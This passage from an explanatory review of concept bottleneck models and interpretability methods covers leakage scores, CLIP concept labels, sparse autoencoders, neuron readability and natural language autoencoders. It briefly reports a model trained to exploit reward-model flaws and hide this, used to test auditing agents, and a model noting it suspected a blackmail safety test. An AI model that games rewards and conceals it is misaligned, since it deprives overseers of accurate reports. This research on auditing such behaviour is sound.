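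LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 from the true labels, which makes the maximum score 1.

Suppose there are three concepts. The true labels give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 as ℓ grows, and the model's scores give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.05, and the last counts as 0. Their average is 0.133, Z is 0.333, and LEAK is 0.4.

In simulations the score behaved as intended. It was 0.02 for random concepts and 0.96 when every concept was the answer plus some noise. (Other measures of leakage use information theory instead of F1.)

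The 0.99 for LLaVA-Phi3 on faces is therefore alarming, because scores with names like "oval face" must contain a lot of other information about gender. Training on reference labels didn't prevent leakage either, as the score was still 0.41.

A low score is harder to interpret, because LEAK only measures how much better a model's concepts predict the task than the true labels do. The Grounding DINO model scored 0.06 on shapes, but it could barely do the task. On birds, the true labels almost identify the species, so they are very hard to beat. That probably explains how the label-free CBM could score 0.01 there with such poor concepts.

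### Does CLIP respond to the concept or to the class?

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the many reasons labels can be wrong. CLIP may recognise a fox and give "tail" a high score whether or not the tail is in the picture.

They chose a concept, a class that normally has it and a class that doesn't, which gave three groups of images. They then computed CLIP's average score for the concept in each group. They did this for ImageNet, birds and MonumAI, a dataset of monuments with concepts such as arches and columns.

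| Dataset | Usual class, concept visible | Usual class, concept not visible | Other class, no concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

On ImageNet, the score was only 0.17 lower when the concept was missing from the picture, and a further 4.36 lower when the class also changed. The researchers repeated each comparison ten times with random samples. The group without the concept had the higher average in 40% of comparisons on ImageNet and MonumAI and in 50% on birds, where CLIP did no better than chance.

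The test is somewhat biased against CLIP, because the images without the concept included more close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. But to cancel the concept's effect on all three datasets, the close-ups would have to raise scores by about as much as the concept does in each one, which seems unlikely.

Kazmierczak and colleagues split CLIP's concept score into a part that comes from the concept itself (S_object), a part that comes from everything that suggests it (S_context), and a small remainder. When context dominates, the explanation is circular. The model recognises a fox and scores "tail" highly because foxes have tails, and the tail is then given as a reason for predicting a fox. Task accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because context is often excellent evidence for the class. Label-free CBMs filter class names out of the vocabulary, but the class can still determine the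 scores.

This matters most for unusual cases. A doctor who checks whether a model has found bone spurs wants to know about the patient's knee, so a score that mostly reflects how often similar knees have bone spurs would be misleading.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) examines the concept layer separately from the final predictor. It defines the concept layer as faithful if it has the lowest achievable average error against the true concept labels on images from the actual task. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it ignores how the predictor uses the concept scores.

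Their main experiment uses Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which every object has a shape, a colour and a texture. The task is to identify one object from 36 possibilities. They trained concept layers on different images or labels and attached two predictors to each. One learned to predict the class from the concept scores, as usual. The other applied the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

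| Concepts learned from | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained predictor | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of true labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
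| Task images, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor is almost perfect in every row. It learns whatever relationship exists between the scores and the classes, even when the scores are wrong. Tapli and colleagues' models similarly learned from concepts that were random letter strings.

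Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO's labels led to 85% concept accuracy but only 4% accuracy under the correct rule, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most of the correct labels are "no", and a detector that finds almost nothing will still be right most of the time.

The first four rows are post-hoc CBMs and show the risk of learning concepts from other data. The layer trained on visually different images was 98% accurate on images of that kind but 77% accurate on the task, because stripes in an abstract pattern don't look like stripes on a small square. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier that uses backbone features to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from the task's images, and compute 2(1 − 2ε),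 where ε is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 2 if the classifier is always right.

On Elements, this number correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. The correlation was above 0.85 when they paired the bird dataset with Broden, a dataset of labelled everyday objects and textures, though two datasets allow only four pairings. They also had to match "upperparts" on a bird to "body" in Broden, so some of the error there may arise because the two labels mean different things.

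The row with random label errors is the encouraging one. After a quarter of the labels are flipped, 75% of images with a triangle still have the label "triangle", against 25% of the others, so a model can still learn the difference. Systematic errors do more damage. If a labeller marks "boat" whenever there is water, the model learns to detect water. The condition for harmless errors is

E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) × f(x)] = 0

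where c̃ is the machine's label and c* the true one. In words, the mistakes must not be correlated with the backbone's features. The mistakes in the fox example are of the harmful kind, because they follow the class, and a good backbone represents the class very well. On bird photographs, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all significantly correlated with the features.

### Do the repairs and newer models help?

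One repair is to make CLIP attend to the right part of the image. CLIP's image encoder contains many attention heads, which combine information from different patches of the image. Kazmierczak and colleagues weight each head by how well its most active patches overlap with outlines of the concepts, then keep only the part of the score that comes from the object. The AUC for detecting whether a concept was present, where 0.5 is again chance, rose from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on monuments and from 0.485 to 0.533 on birds. Task accuracy fell by less than one point on each. The improvement is small, and the method requires images with outlined concepts.

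Detection models such as Grounding DINO must locate a concept in the image, which should make it harder to infer a tail from a fox's face. This works well on birds, where the CBM trained on Grounding DINO's labels had a concept AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.25 for CLIP and 0.91 for reference labels. Grounding DINO did badly on faces and artificial shapes. Schmalwasser and colleagues' correlation measure is not enough on its own to choose a labeller, because it ranks Grounding DINO as the best of the three on Elements, where its labels gave the worst result under the correct rule.

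Another option is to adapt the concepts to new images. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) adjusts both the concept vectors and the predictor using unlabelled images from the new setting, and reports an average accuracy gain of 15.15%. But a predictor can become more accurate without the concepts becoming more correct, as the Elements results show.

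Newer models reduce the error in some comparisons. Replacing CLIP with DINOv3 (2025) raised accuracy under the correct rule from 54% to 78% on Elements, although concept accuracy hardly changed. LLaVA-Phi3 gave better labels than CLIP on birds and faces but worse ones on rendered shapes. These are all fairly small models, and Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of their cost. The worst results come from artificial shapes, which are very unlike the photographs these models mostly learned from. The best multimodal models of late 2026 would presumably have little trouble labelling simple shapes such as a red cube. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) already uses multimodal language models to summarise and score concepts.

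It is less clear that a stronger model would stop inferring that a tail is present because the image shows a fox. A model that has learned more about foxes has more to base that inference on, and Kazmierczak and colleagues ran their test only on CLIP.

People could test whether a foundation model labels concepts correctly by checking a sample of its labels. Checking 100 examples for each of the 33,732 concepts in Atlas would take about 3.4 million answers, slightly fewer than crowdworkers gave for the original bird dataset. The sample would need to include many cases where the context suggests a concept that isn't there, because a random sample would contain few of them.

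## Can concepts be discovered inside a trained model?

Better labels only help with concepts already on the list. Another approach is to search a trained model for the units it already uses and name them afterwards. This search needs no labelled data and can find concepts that no expert or language model would have proposed. But a network's activations contain many patterns, and researchers disagree about which ones are its concepts.

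### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most searches use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the second network mentioned earlier that rewrites activations as a few active features. Let a be the model's activation for one input, which is a list of numbers. An encoder turns it into feature scores:

s = ReLU(Wa + b)

W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up directions, each multiplied by its score:

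â = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + s_k d_k

The directions d₁ to d_k form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The λ term penalizes the use of features, so most scores end up at zero. Some SAEs drop this penalty and keep only the K highest scores.

Suppose an activation is (1.3, 1.5) and the dictionary has three directions, "red" at (1, 0), "round" at (0, 1) and "tomato" at (0.6, 0.8). Using 1.3 of "red" and 1.5 of "round" rebuilds the activation exactly, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × (1.3 + 1.5) = 0.28. Using 1.98 of "tomato" alone gives about (1.19, 1.58), with a squared error of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.20, for a loss of 0.22. Training therefore favours "tomato", and "red" and "round" score zero even though the picture shows something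 red and round.

The features come without names. A person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. With CLIP, software can also look for a word whose vector points in the same direction as the feature's.

An SAE also can't explain the parts of a model's activations that it fails to reconstruct. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute. The estimate is two years old and was a rough extrapolation from scaling curves, but it shows why a seemingly small increase in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability.

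### From features to a bottleneck

SpLiCE (Bhalla et al., 2024) only partly discovers concepts. It approximates CLIP's vector for an image with a weighted sum of the CLIP vectors for a few words. Nobody has to choose concepts for a particular task, but the words must come from a fixed list.

DN-CBM ("discover-then-name", Rao and colleagues, 2024) learns its concept dictionary from data. The method trains an SAE on CLIP's image features, names each SAE feature after the word with the closest CLIP vector, and then trains a linear classifier on the feature scores. The SAE's training uses no class labels, so the same concepts can serve many classification tasks.

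Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, extended this to parts of images. Their SAE has 8,192 features and describes each small patch of an image with about 12 of them. Before training it, they smooth CLIP's patch features so that patches showing similar things have similar vectors. They train the SAE in nested blocks, where the first block of features has to rebuild the activation on its own, then the first two blocks together, and so on. This pushes broad concepts towards the earlier blocks and details towards the later ones.

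They then work out which concepts are special cases or parts of others, using the ratio

(child's total strength on patches where the parent is also active) / (child's total strength on all patches)

If "sailboat" has strengths of 2, 1 and 1 on three patches, and "ship" is active on the first two, the ratio is (2 + 1)/(2 + 1 + 1) = 3/4. When the ratio is above a threshold, "ship" becomes a parent of "sailboat". Using whole images instead of patches could make "field" a parent of "cow" just because cows tend to stand in fields.

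A detailed feature often represents only what its broader parent features left out, so its direction alone may not match any sensible word. To name it, the method adds the parents' directions to its own and then looks for the closest name.

Wittenmayer and colleagues compared several concept models built on the same mid-sized version of CLIP, so some of these figures are lower than those given earlier.

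| Model | Where its concepts come from | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | No concepts | 80.2% | 55.1% |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | 78.9% | not tested |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 | 75.4% | 50.6% |
| DCBM | Clusters of image crops | 70.5% | 50.9% |
| DN-CBM | SAE on whole images | 79.5% | 55.1% |
| CFM | SAE on patches | 78.9% | 55.4% |

The SAE models lose almost no accuracy, but that is weak evidence about their concepts. An SAE is trained to preserve the activation, and 8,192 features give it ample capacity to do so. A linear classifier should work about as well on a good re-encoding of CLIP's features as on the originals, whether or not anyone has named the SAE's features correctly.

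The human ratings are more informative. Five annotators looked at the top images for each of about 1,000 CFM concepts and rated how consistent they were. More than half of the concepts were rated mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of annotators gave at least "somewhat consistent". For a substantial minority of concepts, the images still had little in common. The concepts' names were much closer to the annotators' own descriptions than randomly drawn names were, but this is a weak test. Wittenmayer and colleagues list naming as something that needs work.

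CFM can do more than classify images. It segments them into labelled regions about as well as its opaque backbone (41.3 against 41.4 on the standard overlap score, averaged over eight benchmarks). It also helps generate captions, and people can remove a concept such as "cake" from them.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

The developer chooses the number of features, and no number is obviously correct. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) compared this choice to a knob that sets the resolution. A few features give a coarse picture that is easier to understand, while many features reveal subtler properties.

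Adding features to CFM barely improved its ImageNet accuracy, which was 78.2% with about 4,000 features and 78.6% with either 8,000 or 16,000. These accuracies are for a different version of CLIP from the one in the table above. A measure of how consistently each feature marks similar image regions fell from 0.488 with about 4,000 features to 0.465 with 8,000 and 0.418 with 16,000.

If SAEs were finding a model's basic units, a bigger dictionary should keep the features of a smaller one and add the ones it missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tested this on language models. Some features of the larger SAEs contained information that the smaller ones lacked, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. But another SAE, trained on the directions in a dictionary, split many of its features into several others. For example, it split a feature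 for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". As in the tomato example, the penalty for using features favors a dictionary that turns common combinations into single entries.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed used to start training. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different seeds, and found that the SAEs shared only about 30% of their features.

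A dictionary can be useful without being unique, since different dictionaries can accurately describe the same model. But two auditors who train their own SAEs on one model could end up with mostly different vocabularies, so it would be hard for either to argue that the model lacks a concept just because their dictionary does.

### Are concepts directions?

The SAE's decoder multiplies each direction by a score and adds the results, so the method only makes sense if the model represents concepts that way. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the version researchers at Anthropic set out in 2024, adding two concept directions combines the concepts, and lengthening a direction strengthens its concept.

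Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both parts. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on the vector's strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

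One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, since Hewitt trained them to behave strangely. Hewitt replies that vectors trained by gradient descent generally steer better than SAE features or averages of activations, and that nobody has a good definition of "natural" that would rule them out. The reply is fair but not conclusive, because a space with thousands of dimensions can contain very odd directions alongside well-behaved ones, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear. The practical lesson is narrower. People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs where it is strongest, and that name may not fit when the feature is weak or when another one is active.

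A CBM with a linear predictor avoids part of this problem because the predictor adds up scores by design, but the network that produces those scores is still nonlinear.

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 image encoders to see whether a concept keeps the same direction from one kind of image to another. To find the direction from two to three, they took images of one kind, such as hand gestures, paired each "two" with a similar "three", and averaged the differences between the paired vectors. They then measured the cosine between this direction and other two-to-three differences. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The baseline used randomly paired images.

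The table gives the percentage of cases, across all models and kinds of image, in which the direction matched better than the baseline.

| Change | Same kind of image | Different kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Two → three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient → modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright → dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |

Concepts almost always have a direction within one kind of image, but often not across kinds. In an encoder trained with class labels, the direction for dots had a cosine of 0.50 with other pairs of dot images but only 0.04 with hand gestures. Even the 0.04 beat the baseline, so the right-hand column, if anything, overstates how much of a direction carries over.

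Encoders trained on images and text did better. For SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, the direction learned from dots had a cosine similarity of 0.54 with the one learned from spheres, but only 0.17 with the one learned from handwritten digits. Models with stronger directions within one kind of image also tended to share them more between kinds. This is encouraging for scaling, since better encoders may represent a concept more consistently across different kinds of image.

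For now, an SAE may well find several features for "three" where a person would expect one. A post-hoc CBM faces the opposite risk. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that a direction learned from one kind of image may mean little on another.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

An SAE would be unnecessary if the network's neurons already stood for concepts. In a language model, a neuron is a single unit in one of the layers that process each token. Researchers mostly gave up on interpreting individual neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network representing more features than it has neurons, using directions nearly at right angles to one another. SAEs were supposed to separate these features.

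In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this reading was mostly wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent oddities look like the ordinary expansion of a neuron's original job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

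For comparison, Cammarata cites a 2023 OpenAI project that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The jump to 90% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the models, tools and definition of success all changed. Cammarata also says the number depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing".

Goodfire's companion article, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and gave the descriptions to a judge model.

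- The judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
- They replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, where 100% is the most that any simulation could have repaired.

Comparing against random text makes the detection test easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, even a vague description such as "American places" would separate most of its passages from random ones. The simulation result is much stronger evidence because the description has to stand in for the neuron inside the model, but that result covers only strong activations.

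*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship, examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the model's internal state. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in two unrelated contexts, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both.

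That example shows why the definition of a concept matters. "Adds the word John" clearly describes what the neuron does, but an auditor couldn't use it to determine whether the model was representing hacking or the Bible. In a companion piece, *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons that might detect harmful text. The chosen neurons generally detected it better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

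Results from older networks are less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata might answer that modern designs have fixed the problem. Architectural improvements alone made 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret in a retrained version of another old image model, up from almost none.

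The more serious difficulty is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

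The same analysis makes Goodfire's sparsity figure less striking. Tigges and colleagues left one always-on expert untouched. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

So individual neurons seem more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. But fully explaining one token would still take more neurons than there are concepts in Atlas, the concept vocabulary of Steerling-8B. Those neurons would have to be grouped or ranked before a person could use the explanation, which brings back much of the work that using neurons was meant to avoid.

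### Concepts that people don't have

A discovered unit may be real and used by the model, yet match nothing on the human list. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to notice this. Its example is someone who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. This person expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who goes down towards the Earth's centre gets closer to both. The flat-earther has no concept of depth, so the two distances seem inconsistent.

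To look for missing concepts of this kind, the researchers train a CBM on the known concepts and an SAE on the same activations. They compare the resulting directions using a similarity measure that gives more weight to whatever changes the predictions of an opaque classifier near its decision boundary. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an SAE feature. The three are "frustrated" when

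sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

For example, if the two distances have a similarity of −0.6, and depth has similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 to them, the product of depth's two similarities is +0.2. This differs in sign from Z, so the pair's frustration score is 0.2 unless another feature gives a larger one.

In 50 simulations of each world, the score was significantly higher on the round Earth than on the flat one (p = 0.005). When the same calculation used ordinary geometric similarity, the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). Parisini and colleagues also report frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept rearranged the directions for the other concepts.

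Their term "contradiction" is a bit strong, because three quantities can all be negatively related to one another without inconsistency. A high score is therefore only a hint that the vocabulary lacks something. The SAE's instability affects the score too, since a different seed might not produce the frustrating feature. Someone also still has to work out what the feature means.

In chess, people have learned such concepts without naming them. Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for directions linked to its choice of moves. They kept the ones that were unusual in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better on new positions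 afterwards. The sample is tiny, and some of the gain could have come from practice. Still, the result suggests that people can learn a concept that has no name, at least if they are world-class experts in a field where a computer can check the answers.

Another option is to invent new words for concepts, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They added new words to a language model and trained them to stand for things people wanted to control, such as the length of a response or the variety among responses. English already has good descriptions of both, so the demonstration doesn't show that the method would work for a concept that is alien to people.

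### Describing activations in sentences

A fixed dictionary forces every explanation to be a weighted list of its entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

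‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the error divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. If the error is 3 and the average squared distance is 10, the fraction is 0.7. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore start by training both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of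 the words.

Free text can express concepts that a dictionary lacks. In one test, AI agents had to work out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA found the cause even without the training data. SAEs trained on the same generic text didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

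Partly for practical reasons like this, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down into a complete set of components. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

But NLA descriptions can be false. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that did not appear in the text. Broad claims about the subject were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. An SAE encoder is too simple to add many inferences of its own, but the verbaliser is itself a capable language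 model and can add plausible ones that the original model never made.

The descriptions are also incomplete. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and even a small part of an activation can matter a great deal. In a safety test involving blackmail, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and the NLA detected this less often than reading the transcript did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens per response, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) presents evidence that language models can put only a small part of their internal processing into words. If the same limit applies to a verbaliser copied from the model, NLAs could miss much of the rest.

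A description might also be true but refer to something that doesn't influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this in a poem where Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time, so that description captured something the model used. Most descriptions are never tested this way. In a CBM, a wrong concept score can cause a wrong prediction, which someone might notice. Claude's answers don't pass through the NLA's text, so a wrong description doesn't affect the output and can't be detected from it.

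## Do predictions depend on what the concepts mean?

Every prediction in a CBM has to pass through the concept scores, so a badly learned concept is supposed to make predictions worse. In many recent CBMs it has almost no effect, because the layers after the backbone are all linear, and a linear model with enough concepts can make the same predictions whatever the concepts are called.

### Two linear layers make one linear layer

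Let f(x) be the backbone's features for an image. Post-hoc and label-free CBMs multiply these features by a matrix W_c, which has one row per concept, to get the concept scores. A second matrix W_f turns the scores into a logit for each class:

prediction = W_f W_c f(x)

The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the features. The concepts restrict it only if some linear classifiers can't be reproduced by any choice of W_f. When W_c has full column rank, meaning that it has as many linearly independent rows as there are features, some choice of W_f reproduces every linear classifier, so the concepts impose no restriction.

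Suppose the backbone has two features, and the concepts "red wing", "hooked beak" and "black body" have the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The best unrestricted classifier has weights (3, −1). The CBM can match it with W_f = (2, 1, −1):

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) − 1 × (0, 2) = (3, −1)

An image with features (4, 1) gets concept scores of 4, 5 and 2, and a logit of 8 + 5 − 2 = 11. The unrestricted classifier gives the same logit, 12 − 1 = 11. Replacing the three concepts with nonsense words would change the rows of W_c, but training could still find weights that combine the new rows into (3, −1), as long as two of them were not multiples of each other.

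The explanation isn't unique either. With weights of (2, 1, −1), "hooked beak" counts in favour of the class. With (4, −1, 0) it counts against the class, and with (3, 0, −0.5) it has no effect. All three sets of weights give every image the same logit.

Full column rank requires at least as many concepts as features, which is common. ResNet-50, a popular backbone, has 2,048 features, and the label-free CBM for ImageNet had 4,505 concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens with fewer. They filled W_c with random numbers and asked how closely a second linear layer could then copy a classifier with weights w. With k concepts and d features, the expected squared error is at most

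λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary most. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added, and the error is zero once k reaches d.

Far fewer concepts may be enough in practice. Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that a network's activations tend to lie near a surface with far fewer than d dimensions, so a modest number of random directions can preserve most of the information. On CIFAR-100, they found that post-hoc CBMs with real concepts did only slightly better than those with the same number of random directions.

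### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. They tested it on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories, using ResNet-50 features and three vocabularies:

- 4,751 relevant concepts written by GPT-3
- 2,500 random strings, such as "yeoxs"
- words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes"

SAIL, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, scored the images against each concept, and the CBM learned to reproduce those scores. With the GPT-3 concepts, a linear CBM classified 88.0% of images correctly. When the concepts were random strings or came from Roman law, it still classified more than 85% correctly. The top five concepts in one of its explanations were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

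Their remedy is to compute the concept scores with two layers separated by a ReLU. They also use distillation, which trains the CBM's final layer to imitate a plain linear classifier on the same features.

| Model, with GPT-3 concepts | ImageNet100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear classifier, no concepts | 91.3% | 47.3% |
| Linear CBM | 88.0% | not given |
| Linear CBM with distillation | 90.4% | not given |
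| Non-linear CBM | 82.3% | 33.6% |
| Non-linear CBM with distillation | 85.5% | 35.4% |

When random strings replaced the GPT-3 concepts, the non-linear model's accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by roughly 25 points and varied much more between training runs. So the vocabulary now makes a real difference, but the model still reached about 60% accuracy with meaningless concepts, on a task where guessing would get 1%.

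The ReLU also doesn't remove the linearity problem so much as move it. The prediction is now

W_f W₂ ReLU(W₁ f(x))

and W_f and W₂ still multiply into a single matrix. With enough concepts, the final layer can build any linear classifier it likes from the hidden units, the outputs of the ReLU. Random strings probably do worse because hidden units trained to reproduce SAIL's scores for gibberish contain less information about the classes.

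Distillation is a strange fix here because it rewards the CBM for imitating the classifier that the bottleneck was supposed to restrict. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models need further checks for leakage.

Even with distillation, the non-linear CBM trails the plain classifier by almost 6 points on ImageNet100 and 12 on Places365. The gap on ImageNet100 depends heavily on the backbone and on the vision-language model that scores the concepts:

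| Backbone | Plain classifier | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 88.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 96.1% |

Changing the backbone moves accuracy by 6 points when SigLIP is the scorer, while changing the scorer moves it by less than 3 points when the Perception Encoder is the backbone. However, Tapli and colleagues report the random-string test only for ResNet features. The 0.4-point gap in the bottom row could mean that the concepts are excellent or that the bottleneck restricts very little.

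### Can entropy spot a useless vocabulary?

Tapli and colleagues' entropy measure is supposed to catch irrelevant concepts before training. For each image, it takes the 100 highest concept scores, converts them into probabilities p that add up to 1, and computes

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is highest, at about 4.61, when all 100 concepts score equally, and lower when a few stand out. With SAIL's scores on ImageNet100, H was 3.66 for the GPT-3 concepts, 4.50 for the Roman law concepts and 4.57 for random strings.

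The results with SAIL overstate how well the entropy measure works. With CLIP's scores on the same images, entropy was almost identical for the GPT-3 concepts (4.479) and the Roman law terms (4.480). On bird photographs, CLIP's scores produced a lower entropy for the Roman law terms (4.42) than for the real bird attributes (4.46), so the measure ranked the legal terms as more relevant. The Roman law terms scored better than the relevant concepts in 4 of the 12 combinations tested, although Tapli and colleagues write that relevant concepts are clearly separated across all datasets and models. They also made a list of bird attributes in which a quarter of the entries were random words, and used entropy to choose which entries to delete. This removed the random words only slightly more often than deleting entries at random did.

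### Limiting how many concepts each class can use

A more direct remedy is to limit how many concepts the final layer can combine. In the example with two features, a limit of one concept would make the bottleneck a real constraint, because no single row is a multiple of (3, −1). The closest the model could get is 3 × "red wing", which leaves out the second feature.

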